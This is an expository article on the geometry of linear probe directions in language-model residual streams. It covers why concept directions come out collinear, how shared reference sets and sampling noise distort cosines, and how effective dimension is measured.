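# Effective dimension and collinearity of linear probe directions in the residual stream

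## What are probe directions, and when are they collinear?

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regressor trained to read a concept, such as honesty, anger or refusal, from a language model's internal activations. Training produces a vector, which interpretability researchers often treat as the direction in which the model represents the concept. Some studies now fit a thousand such directions in a single model. Many of these vectors point in similar directions, which statisticians call collinearity. A thousand directions may therefore include far fewer than a thousand independent ones, and a direction labeled "warmth" may also respond to several other things.

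### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream at each token position as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from this vector through a linear map and adds its result back. The vector has d dimensions, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

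We could rotate the whole residual stream, and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behavior. This gives us little reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something by itself, so researchers look for directions, which can lie at any angle to the axes.

The layers are nonlinear, so it is less obvious why a concept should lie along a straight direction. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, attribute this to the architecture, arguing that a feature the model reads out through a linear map has to sit in a fixed linear subspace, whatever the context. To test this, they trained a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear output head in place of the usual linear one. In runs where the model did not find the well-known circular solution, the head reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe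 on the same activations reached about 20%. The activations therefore held the information in a form that a linear probe could not use. The argument covers only features that the model reads out linearly, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

### Two ways to fit a direction

Both common methods start from examples with the concept and examples without it. The researcher picks a layer and a token position, often the last token, and records the activation x for each example.

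Logistic regression models the log-odds that an example has the concept as a linear function of the activation:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

Here w·x is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the predicted probabilities p fit the labels. The probe direction is the weight vector w, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes.

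The difference in means needs no training. It subtracts the mean activation of the examples without the concept from the mean of those with it:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A new activation x then gets the score v·x. The two methods can disagree even on clean data. For example, suppose that in two dimensions truth moves an activation by (1, 0) and falsehood by (−1, 0), while a formal tone adds (1, 1) and an informal tone subtracts (1, 1).

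| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, formal | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| True, informal | (0, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| False, formal | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| False, informal | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 |

The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference in means is (2, 0), which points exactly along the truth direction. It classifies badly because an informal truth and a formal falsehood both score 0. Logistic regression without regularisation converges to the direction (1, −1), which separates all four statements because it is perpendicular to the tone direction. The two probe directions are 45 degrees apart.

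Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, described this as a weakness of logistic regression for finding the feature itself. They also proved that if both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ (the table of how the coordinates vary together within a class), logistic regression with unlimited data finds the direction Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻). This is the same direction as the difference in means, μ⁺ − μ⁻, when the within-class variation is equal in every direction. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, distinguished the two vectors by purpose. One is the normal of a separating plane, and the other is the direction in which to move an activation so that the model treats the concept as having the opposite value. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses both, with the raw difference in means for tracing circuits and a covariance-corrected version only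 for measuring accuracy.

The difference in means recovered the truth direction above only because formal and informal statements were equally common in both classes. If every true statement were formal and every false one informal, the difference would be (4, 2), tilted towards tone. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* that, for computer programs, the difference in means likewise mixes correctness with every incidental property, such as coding style, that systematically accompanies it.

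### Angles, projections and rank

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite directions). The sign hardly matters for collinearity, since a direction for "cold" that is the exact reverse of a direction for "warm" adds no new dimension.

To project an activation x onto a direction, one first scales the direction to length 1, giving û, and then takes the inner product û·x. This number says how far x extends along û. Projecting the direction out means subtracting that part:

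x′ = x − (û·x)û

The result is perpendicular to û. If we project (1, 0) out of the four activations in the table, the true statements become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and so do the false ones. Concept erasure methods, which aim to make a concept unreadable, build on this operation.

The span of a set of vectors is the set of all their weighted sums, and the rank is the number of dimensions in the span. A set is linearly dependent when at least one vector is an exact weighted sum of the others, which makes the rank smaller than the number of vectors. Sometimes the way the vectors are computed guarantees this. For example, if a researcher takes the mean activation for each of 50 emotions and subtracts the average of all 50 means from each one, the resulting vectors sum to zero, so their rank is at most 49. Otherwise, noise in the data almost always prevents exact dependence, as long as the number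 of vectors doesn't exceed the dimension of the residual stream. The rank of 50 probe directions will therefore usually be 50, however similar they are.

Near-collinearity is therefore the more useful notion. A direction is nearly dependent on others when little of it is left after one projects out their span. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.99 are the obvious case, but dependence can also hide from a table of pairwise cosines. Take these three vectors:

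- (1, 0, 0)
- (−0.5, 0.87, 0)
- (−0.5, −0.87, 0.1)

Each pair of the three vectors has a cosine of about −0.5, which is not high. Yet the vectors sum to (0, 0, 0.1), and only about 1% of the third one's squared length lies outside the plane of the first two. Larger sets can be linearly dependent with even smaller cosines. For example, the sum of 25 mutually perpendicular unit vectors, rescaled to length 1, has a cosine of only 0.2 with each of them, although it is an exact linear combination of them. For this reason, measures of effective dimension such as the participation ratio take the whole set into account.

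### What cosine should one expect by chance?

A cosine of 0.16 is large in the residual stream, though it would look negligible in two or three dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. For d = 4096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so about 95% of random pairs have cosines between −0.031 and 0.031.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) reports cosines between 1,036 concept directions in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with d = 4096. At layer 22, the direction for warmth versus coldness had a cosine of 0.943 with empathy versus indifference and 0.850 with care versus harm. The median cosine between warmth and the other 1,035 concepts was 0.163, about ten standard deviations above the chance mean. If the directions were random, even the most similar of the roughly 536,000 pairs would almost certainly have a cosine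 below 0.1.

Beating this baseline is easy, though, because directions fitted to one model's activations wouldn't be expected to behave like random draws. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) compared a direction for a population's preferences with 11 concept directions. Seven of the cosines fell outside the random band at the 5% level, with magnitudes of just 0.03 to 0.08. The study also built directions for six concepts twice from identical prompts, changing only the model that wrote the example texts, and the two versions of the same concept had a mean cosine of 0.667. A cosine of 0.05 can therefore be statistically significant but small compared with the uncertainty in the concept's direction.

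### Why some overlap is normal

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs to represent many more than d concepts. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. When each feature was inactive 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, where activating one feature makes its neighbours appear slightly active too. This seldom matters when features are rare, because two are seldom active together.

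This arrangement requires much less overlap between directions in high-dimensional spaces than in two dimensions, because the number of directions that can be almost perpendicular to one another, within a fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with d. A set of more than d such directions is still linearly dependent, but no pair has to overlap much. The same researchers cautioned that it was very unclear how far their results would carry over to real networks. If they do, superposition predicts that cosines between concept directions will generally not be zero. It gives no particular reason to expect a cosine of 0.943 between warmth and empathy, since a network that packs unrelated features efficiently keeps their overlaps small.

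### Three claims about a direction

When researchers say they have found "the honesty direction", they may mean that the direction detects honesty, that it influences how honestly the model behaves, or that it represents only honesty, and each of these claims needs separate evidence.

Detection is the easiest to show and to overstate. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that logistic regression classified every training example correctly for all 148 concepts tested, because the activations had far more dimensions than there were examples. Perfect training accuracy means very little in that setting, so detection should be judged by accuracy on examples the probe has not seen, preferably from a different source.

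To test whether a direction influences a model's output, researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it runs. Marks and Tegmark fitted directions to statements about cities, then used them to shift LLaMA-2-13B's judgements of whether statements about Spanish vocabulary were true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The difference in means scored 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction 0.13, although the two classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were much closer, at 0.58 and 0.55. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, examined truthfulness and sentiment in three instruction-tuned models. In each model, the best direction for steering differed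 from the best for probing and was closer to the difference in means. When they repeated the comparison at a range of layers, this separation held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

A direction can influence a model's output without representing the concept it is named after. Marks and Tegmark also fitted a direction to text unrelated to facts, in which the two classes differed only in whether the last token was a likely or an unlikely continuation. Probes trained on this text did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements. The difference in means still scored 0.70 at shifting the 13-billion-parameter model's output from false to true. They suggest this may be because the true statements in the vocabulary test were also nearly always the probable ones (correlation 0.95). With a steering experiment on those statements alone, one could easily have mistaken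 a "probable text" direction for a truth direction.

Collinearity most undermines the claim that a probe direction isolates one concept. The warmth and empathy directions, for example, have a cosine of 0.943. The warmth direction may still detect warmth well, and adding it may still make a model's replies warmer. But each unit of movement along it is also 0.943 units of movement along the empathy direction, and the part perpendicular to empathy has a length of only 0.33. An experimenter who sees the model's behaviour change therefore cannot tell which concept was responsible. *From Stories to Features* found that every concept's distance from its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise in its direction. This is good evidence that warmth and empathy are not the same vector, but it does not show what else each vector represents.

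Low cosines do not establish isolation either. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) compares probe directions for six moral foundations. It uses the word "isolation" for a set whose mean pairwise cosine is near 0, and counts the set's dimensions separately. That count is necessary because vectors with low cosines can still be linearly dependent. The 26 vectors described earlier have a mean pairwise cosine of about 0.015, but one of them is a linear combination of the other 25.

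One way to isolate a concept is to use pairs of examples that differ only in that concept. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for code correctness by planting a single small bug in each working program. On BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming tasks, the resulting direction separated the buggy programs from the originals with high accuracy. But it did not carry over to ranking the benchmark's own candidate programs, which had ordinary, messier faults.

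## Why do directions for different concepts come out similar?

Two concept directions can be similar because the model represents the concepts in overlapping ways. The examples used to find the directions can also make them similar, even if the model represents the concepts separately. This happens mainly when the concepts occur together in the examples, when several concepts share a reference set, or when the examples for different concepts share incidental features such as topic or length. Researchers can test for each of these causes, and any similarity the tests don't explain may reflect real overlap in the model.

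### Concepts that occur together in the probing data

Suppose a model represents two concepts, A and B, along perpendicular axes. Each concept is either present (+1) or absent (−1), so an example with both has the activation (1, 1) and an example with only A has (1, −1). In a researcher's 100 examples, the two concepts usually appear together:

| | B present | B absent |
|---|---|---|
| A present | 40 | 10 |
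| A absent | 10 | 40 |

The correlation between the labels is 0.6. Among the 50 examples with A, the average value of B is (40 − 10)/50 = 0.6, so their mean activation is (1, 0.6). The mean of the examples without A is (−1, −0.6). The difference in means for A is therefore (2, 1.2), which points along (1, 0.6). By the same argument, the direction for B points along (0.6, 1). Their cosine is

(1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1) / (1² + 0.6²) = 1.2 / 1.36 ≈ 0.88

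With 25 examples in each cell of the table, the differences in means would be (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the cosine would be 0. In general, a label correlation of r gives a cosine of 2r/(1 + r²), so even a correlation of 0.1 gives a cosine of about 0.2.

Balancing the data therefore tests for this cause. A researcher can sometimes do this without new examples by computing the difference in means for A separately among examples with B and examples without B, then averaging the two results. In the example above, both differences are (2, 0). This method works only if every cell of the table contains examples, and only for labelled concepts.

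*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that "beard" and "necktie" have similar directions in a model trained on celebrity photographs, where the two often appear together.

Training a classifier instead of subtracting means doesn't reliably keep correlated attributes out of the direction. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, simulated data in which a second attribute matched the label 90% of the time and had a coordinate five times as large as the label's own. Regularised logistic regression penalises large weights, and a large coordinate needs only a small weight to produce a confident prediction. The classifier therefore relied on the second attribute, and used irrelevant noise coordinates to fit the 10% of cases where the attribute was wrong. This became visible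 on test data in which the attribute matched the label only half the time. Ordinary held-out data would have hidden it because it has the same correlation as the training data. *Probing the Probes* also reports that accurate classifiers often rely heavily on features that predict a concept but are not causally necessary for it.

### A shared reference set

Many studies contrast every concept with the same neutral text. Let a and b be the mean activations for two concepts and n the mean for the neutral text, all measured from the model's overall average activation. The directions are a − n and b − n, and their inner product is

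a·b − a·n − b·n + n·n

Suppose the directions for two concepts are a − n and b − n, where a and b are the mean activations for the concepts and n is the neutral mean. Their dot product is a·b − a·n − b·n + n·n. If a, b and n are independent, they are almost perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, so the first three terms are close to 0. If they also have length 1, the last term is 1 and each direction has length about √2, so the cosine is about 1/2. The directions are similar because both contain −n, even though the concepts are unrelated. The cosine grows with the length of n. If n is s times as long as a and b, the cosine is about s²/(1 + s²), which is 0.2 when n is half as long and 0.8 when it is twice as long.

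This artefact differs from the well-known tendency of all activations in a model to point in similar directions. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports average cosines above 0.90 between the activations for unrelated questions in several Qwen-family models. Subtracting one mean from another cancels any component that all activations share, so that component cannot explain why differences in means are similar.

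*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* measured the shared-reference effect in OLMo-2 1B, using six concepts with little obvious connection (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic). When all six probes used the same 40 neutral statements, the mean pairwise cosine was 0.53. When each concept had its own neutral sentences, matched to its examples in length, syntax and topic, the mean was 0.013. Peak accuracy was 100% in both cases, so the problem could not be detected from accuracy. The 0.53 is close to the theoretical 0.5, but some of it may come from other differences between the shared neutral statements and the concept examples, which were not matched.

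Giving each concept its own matched reference set is a good test. Randomly splitting one neutral pool in half is not enough, because the halves have nearly the same mean.

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) fitted two directions in Gemma-2-9B-IT. One separated harmful requests from normal questions, and the other separated questions about the model itself from the same normal questions. The cosine between the two directions was 0.252. To check whether the shared normal questions caused this geometry, the researchers trained a classifier directly on harmful requests against questions about the model. It separated them perfectly in cross-validation. The mean score was 81.2 for harmful requests, −78.4 for questions about the model and 2.9 for normal questions, and the researchers concluded that the geometry was not an artefact of the shared questions.

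However, the pure artefact would produce the same pattern. If a, b and n are perpendicular and equally long, then along a − b, a scores above zero, b scores equally far below zero and n scores 0, but a − n and b − n still have a cosine of 0.5. The test is good evidence that the two kinds of prompt differ, but it doesn't show how much of the 0.252 comes from the shared normal questions.

Other studies subtract the average of all the concepts instead of a neutral mean, which reverses the sign of the artefact. If the k concept means are independent and of equal length, every pair of the resulting directions has a cosine of −1/(k − 1). *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) contrasts each of eight emotions with the mean of the other seven. This gives the same directions as subtracting the mean of all eight, so unrelated emotions would have cosines of about −0.14. The effect almost disappears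 in larger sets, such as the 171 emotions in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), where subtracting the overall mean gives an expected cosine of about −0.006.

### By-products of the stimuli

If the same incidental difference, such as topic, language, style or length, separates the two classes for many concepts, all their directions include it. Suppose each direction is the sum of its own concept part, of length 1, and a shared part of length s that comes from the incidental difference. If all these parts are perpendicular, the cosine between any two directions is s²/(1 + s²), which is 0.5 when s = 1. If the incidental difference accompanies the presence of one concept and the absence of another, the cosine between their directions is negative, or −0.5 when s = 1.

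Text length is easy to overlook, but it can affect a probe direction if long texts have different mean activations from short ones and one class has more long texts. Length also affects the similarity between individual texts. Researchers often average a text's activations over all its tokens, and *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows that the cosine between two such averages rises with the length of the texts, whatever their content. This happens because longer texts average out more of the variation between tokens, leaving mostly the component that all activations share. That shared component cancels in a difference in means.

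One remedy is to project out directions that vary a lot in neutral text. The emotion study that *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* reproduces ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation in a dataset, on emotionally neutral transcripts. It then took enough components to explain 50% of the variance and projected them out of every emotion vector. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* applied the same procedure with 12,810 neutral examples and cautioned that it may also discard information about sentiment. A drop in cosines after this step could therefore mean that it removed a by-product or part of the concepts. The projection may also miss by-products that vary little in neutral text.

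Changing the source of the examples is a cleaner test. *From Stories to Features* used stories by two language models, each of which wrote 500 stories per side of each concept pair. Directions from one writer's stories had a median cosine of about 0.87 with directions for the same concepts from the other's. Two random halves of the mixed collection, each also with 500 stories per side, gave directions that agreed at a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995. Changing the writer therefore changed the directions far more than random variation in the sample of stories did.

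This shows that the writer affects individual directions, but the effect raises cosines between concepts only if it is similar across concepts. One could check this by comparing the direction for A from one writer's stories with the direction for B from the other's. If the cosine is much lower than when both directions come from the same writer, a by-product of the writing probably explains the difference. The comparison would not reveal by-products common to both writers, such as a tendency to make every cruel character speak in short sentences.

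### Overlap in the model itself

If the model actually stores A along (1, 0) and B along (0.5, 0.87), the differences in means on perfectly balanced data with no by-products are (2, 0) and (1, 1.74). Their cosine is 0.5, and better examples would not reduce it.

Models may give related concepts overlapping directions because the overlap is useful. The toy networks in the previous section stored features that occurred independently, so overlap between them only caused errors. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) instead studied networks that compress records of which words appear in passages of internet text. Many of these words occur together, and the networks arranged them according to how they co-occur. Overlap can then help, because the presence of one word adds to the evidence for the other. If language models do the same, co-occurrence in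 their training text will make the directions for related concepts overlap, and balancing the probing data afterwards will not remove that overlap.

Some of the best evidence for real overlap comes from *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, which compared directions for six moral foundations (categories of moral concern, such as care and loyalty). These directions had a mean pairwise cosine of 0.26, even though each foundation had its own matched neutral sentences. The same design gave 0.013 for the six unrelated concepts, so the matching procedure and the probes can't easily explain the difference. But moral sentences also tend to be emotionally charged, and the study did not test a matched set of emotional but non-moral concepts, so the common component may be emotion rather than morality.

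The same study measured these cosines through early training. The mean rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then fell to 0.29 by step 36,000 while accuracy stayed at 96% to 98%. This fits a model that first learns a broad moral or emotional distinction and then separates the foundations a little further. The low starting value is weak evidence, though, because probes on the untrained model were at chance accuracy and their directions would have been mostly noise.

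Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, fitted probes for 16 concepts in four categories: sports events, populated places, animals and film genres. Concepts from the same category generally had more similar directions in all three models they studied. But GPT-4o wrote the example texts, and descriptions of two sports events probably share much of their vocabulary. The similarity could therefore come from real overlap between the concepts, by-products of the example texts, or both.

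### Sampling noise usually hides similarity

A direction computed from a limited number of examples is the true direction plus some random error. In a high-dimensional space, this error is nearly perpendicular to the true direction and to the error in other directions. It therefore barely changes the inner product between two concepts, but it makes both vectors longer, which lowers their cosine:

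observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r_A × r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the reliabilities of the two directions, meaning the share of each measured direction's squared length that comes from the true direction. If each direction's error is as long as the true direction, both reliabilities are 0.5, and a true cosine of 0.9 will be measured as 0.45. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the same formula for correlations, and the psychologist Charles Spearman published the underlying argument in 1904.

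Noise can also make two directions similar when they are computed from some of the same examples. For example, we could draw three random samples of equal size from the same texts, label them "A", "B" and "neutral", and subtract the neutral mean from the means of the other two. The resulting directions would have a cosine of about 0.5 even though there is no real difference between the samples, because both directions contain the same error from the neutral sample. Using a separate neutral sample for each direction removes this effect.

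To estimate reliability, a researcher can randomly split the examples for a concept into two halves, compute a direction from each, and take the cosine between them. This is the split-half reliability, and it is usually averaged over many random splits. Because each half has only half the data, it understates the reliability of the full direction. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

r = 2h / (1 + h)

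where h is the split-half cosine. Dividing the observed cosine by √(r_A × r_B) then gives an estimate of the true one. For example, suppose two directions have an observed cosine of 0.45 and a split-half cosine of 0.5 each. The reliability of each full direction is 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67, so the corrected cosine is 0.45/0.67 ≈ 0.68. Using the split-half value of 0.5 directly would give 0.9, which is too high.

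Another approach avoids the Spearman–Brown step by using half-samples throughout. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives it for correlations between the decisions of two systems. For directions, the method takes the cosine between each half of A and each half of B, then divides the geometric mean of these four cosines by the geometric mean of the two split-half cosines. The derivation assumes that the errors in A and B are uncorrelated, but a shared neutral sample would correlate them.

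The correction works poorly when reliability is low. *Measured or Real?* (2026) simulated it for correlations between noisy measurements, including cases with a reliability of 0.2. In a sizable share of the low-reliability runs, the product of the two estimated reliabilities was zero or negative, so the formula gave no usable result. A small positive product can also mislead, because a slight error in the denominator causes a large error in the corrected cosine.

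Split-half reliability measures only the error that differs between halves, so a by-product that appears in both halves makes a direction look more reliable. The directions in *From Stories to Features* had split-half cosines above 0.99, yet changing the writer reduced agreement to about 0.87.

### How much do directions vary between samples?

For a difference in means, the expected split-half cosine follows from the amount of data and how far apart the classes are. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives it as

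h ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of examples per class, d is the dimension of the residual stream, and ρ is the distance between the class means divided by σ, the standard deviation of one coordinate within a class. Each half has n/2 examples per class, so the error in each coordinate of the difference between class means has variance 4σ²/n. Over d coordinates, this error adds 4dσ²/n to the expected squared length, while the true direction contributes ρ²σ². The formula above is the true direction's share of the total.

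Varshney tested this on harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 256 prompts per class and d = 1536. The classes were far apart, with ρ between 33 and 61 across layers, and the split-half cosines were 0.978 to 0.994. The formula was correct to within 0.001 at all six layers. For a subtler concept with ρ = 5 and the same amount of data, κ is about 4.2 and the expected split-half cosine is only 0.51.

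These values also help to judge whether two directions really differ. Varshney recomputed the refusal direction after compressing the model's weights to 4 bits and found a cosine of 0.965 with the original. Directions from two halves of the data within the compressed model had a higher cosine, 0.980 with a standard deviation of 0.005, so the compression had probably rotated the direction.

Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier and much larger resampling experiment for their Gaussian Concept Subspace method. They used GPT-4o to write 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts for each of 16 concepts. For each concept, they trained 1,000 logistic-regression probes, each on a random sample of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative texts. For the concept "bird", directions from different samples typically had cosines between 0.8 and 0.9. Any two samples shared about a fifth of their texts, so directions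 from non-overlapping samples would probably have been somewhat less similar.

Zhao and colleagues used this variation to represent each concept as a distribution of directions. They fitted a Gaussian to the 1,000 vectors, treating each coordinate as independent, and drew new concept vectors from near its centre. They suggested that the spread might reflect a concept with several facets, which occupies a subspace rather than a line. Sampling noise around a single direction would also produce a spread, but that spread would shrink with more data, while one caused by a real subspace would remain. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found that the variance of concept vectors falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples used as the contrast. This favours the view that much of the spread is noise.

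Newer results from *From Stories to Features* point the same way. The ranges cover the median concept in three models:

| Stories per side in each sample | Cosine between separate samples |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 250, in matched pairs | 0.988–0.990 |
| 500, in matched pairs | 0.994–0.995 |

If noise falls in inverse proportion to the number of stories, extrapolating from the cosines at 8 stories gives 0.91 to 0.93 at 128 stories, which is what the study found. The same calculation gives about 0.96 at 250 stories. The measured values there are higher, probably because both stories in each matched pair begin from the same setup, so much of the irrelevant variation cancels.

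Estimating a direction precisely takes far more data than classifying stories with it. With 8 stories per side, the median direction ranked a story with the concept above one without it 81% to 93% of the time, even though a second sample would have given a very different vector. Some concepts also need more data than others. Truthfulness versus lying and loyalty versus betrayal were among the slowest 5% to converge in every model, so noise would lower their cosines with other concepts more than it would for most pairs.

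Some stability figures are inflated because the samples overlap. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for most of 36 datasets, directions from 100 pairs of examples had a cosine above 0.9 with a reference direction from 500 pairs. The 100 pairs were part of the 500, so if noise falls as 1/N, a cosine of 0.9 with the reference corresponds to only about 0.76 between directions from two separate samples of 100 pairs.

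The moral-foundation directions raise the same issue because each came from only 32 pairs. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* resampled those pairs with replacement and found cosines of about 0.8 or higher with the original directions in the middle and late layers. For a simple difference in means, a cosine of 0.8 would imply a reliability of only about 0.44, because resampling adds new error to a direction that already contains some. The corrected cosine between foundations could then be as high as 0.6, rather than the reported 0.26. The study used trained probe weights, which may not follow this arithmetic exactly, but the true overlap is probably larger than reported.

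## How is the effective dimension of a set of directions measured?

Eight probe directions with a cosine of 0.5 between every pair are linearly independent, so their rank is 8. Measures of effective dimension give a value below 8 because the directions overlap considerably. The common measures give values from 1.8 to 7 for this set, although they all summarise the same eigenvalues.

### From directions to eigenvalues

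The k directions, each scaled to length 1, form the rows of a matrix V with d columns. The k × k Gram matrix G = VVᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair. Its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₖ describe how the vectors' total squared length is divided among perpendicular axes. The first axis captures as much of that total as possible, and λ₁ is the amount it captures. Each later axis captures as much as possible of what remains. The eigenvalues add up to k because every vector has length 1. They also equal the squares of the singular values of V, which many studies compute instead.

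In the example, the first axis runs along the sum of the eight vectors. Each vector has an inner product of 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5 with that sum. The sum's squared length is therefore 8 × 4.5 = 36, so its length is 6 and each vector's projection onto it has length 4.5/6 = 0.75. The eight squared projections add up to 8 × 0.75² = 4.5, which is the first eigenvalue. By symmetry, the remaining 3.5 divides evenly among the other seven axes, so each has an eigenvalue of 0.5.

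### Five measures

Each eigenvalue's share of the total is p = λ/k, which here is 0.5625 for the first axis and 0.0625 for each of the others.

| Measure | Definition | Eight vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic rank | Number of eigenvalues above zero | 8 |
| Components for 90% | Fewest axes that hold 90% of the total | 7 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | exp(−Σ p ln p) | 4.6 |
| Participation ratio | (Σλ)² / Σλ² | 2.9 |
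| Stable rank | Total divided by the largest eigenvalue | 1.8 |

The participation ratio is 8² / (4.5² + 7 × 0.5²) = 64/22 ≈ 2.9. The entropy of the shares is 1.54, and exp(1.54) ≈ 4.6. The stable rank is 8/4.5 ≈ 1.8. For the 90% rule, the target is 7.2. The six largest axes total 7.0, so seven are needed.

*Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020) shows that three of these measures belong to one family, based on the Rényi entropies. The entropy-based rank has order 1, the participation ratio has order 2 and the stable rank has infinite order. Higher orders give more weight to the largest eigenvalues, so the stable rank never exceeds the participation ratio, which never exceeds the entropy-based rank. All three equal n when n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero.

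The three measures can differ widely on real data. Del Giudice computed them for 30 personality traits in a survey of 617,180 people and got 17.5 for the entropy-based rank, 10.8 for the participation ratio and 4.4 for the third measure. He recommends the entropy-based rank for general use and the participation ratio as a more conservative estimate. He considers the third too insensitive for most purposes because it uses only the largest eigenvalue. He calls rules such as "80% or 90% of the total" simple and often arbitrary. In the example, one axis is enough to reach 50% of the total, but reaching 90% takes seven.

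*Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) notes that the participation ratio is widely used in neuroscience for the activity of populations of neurons. The vectors in the example have a participation ratio of 2.9 but do not lie close to a three-dimensional subspace, since the best three axes hold only 5.5 of the total of 8, or 69%.

The names of these measures are not used consistently. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, defined the entropy-based measure on unsquared singular values. Applied to the Gram matrix G, whose singular values are its eigenvalues, their definition gives 4.6. Applied to V itself, it gives 7.2, because the shares become 0.3 and seven of 0.1. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, use "effective rank" for the participation ratio of a set of directions. According to a set of *Lecture notes*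 (2020) on kernel functions, the trace of a matrix divided by its largest eigenvalue is the stable rank of the matrix's square root. The 1.8 in the table is therefore the stable rank of V, while the stable rank of G is 1.1. An effective dimension is hard to interpret unless the study gives both the formula and the matrix.

### Why the participation ratio levels off

Suppose every pair of k unit vectors has the same cosine ρ. The eigenvalues sum to k. The sum of their squares equals the sum of the squared entries of the Gram matrix, as it does for any symmetric matrix. There are k diagonal entries equal to 1 and k(k − 1) other entries equal to ρ, so

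participation ratio = k² / (k + k(k − 1)ρ²) = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ²)

As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ²:

| Cosine | 8 vectors | 50 vectors | 1,000 vectors | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 6.3 | 16.9 | 24.4 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 33.6 | 91.0 | 100 |

The formula also holds for unequal cosines if we replace ρ² with the mean squared cosine over all pairs. The participation ratio of a set of unit vectors therefore depends only on that mean and on k. For the 1,036 directions in *From Stories to Features*, the reported participation ratio of 10.3 is within 1% of its limit for large k, so adding more concepts with similar cosines would barely change it.

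For random directions in d dimensions, the mean squared cosine is about 1/d, so the participation ratio approaches d as the number of directions grows. But 1,036 random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a participation ratio of about 827, so 827 is a better baseline than 1,036.

Other measures don't level off in the same way. For 1,000 vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.5, they give:

- stable rank: 2.0
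- participation ratio: 4.0
- entropy-based rank: 63
- components for 90%: 800
- algebraic rank: 1,000

The measures differ so much because half of each vector's squared length lies along one shared axis and the other half lies along an axis of its own. The shared axis dominates the first two measures, and the many small eigenvalues raise the others. A set of 1,000 concept vectors can therefore have a participation ratio of 4 even though about half of each vector's squared length remains after projecting out the other 999.

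A set of vectors can also have a high participation ratio despite an exact dependence among them. The 26 vectors described earlier, 25 perpendicular ones and their rescaled sum, have a participation ratio of 24.1, which suggests nearly full independence. But their smallest eigenvalue is 0, so at least one vector is a combination of the others. To find near-dependence, researchers should check the smallest eigenvalues as well as the effective dimension.

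### Choices that change the number

If the vectors are not normalised, longer ones count for more. Eight perpendicular vectors, seven of length 1 and one of length 3, have one eigenvalue of 9 and seven of 1. These are in the same proportions as one of 4.5 and seven of 0.5, so the participation ratio is again 2.9, even though none of the vectors overlap.

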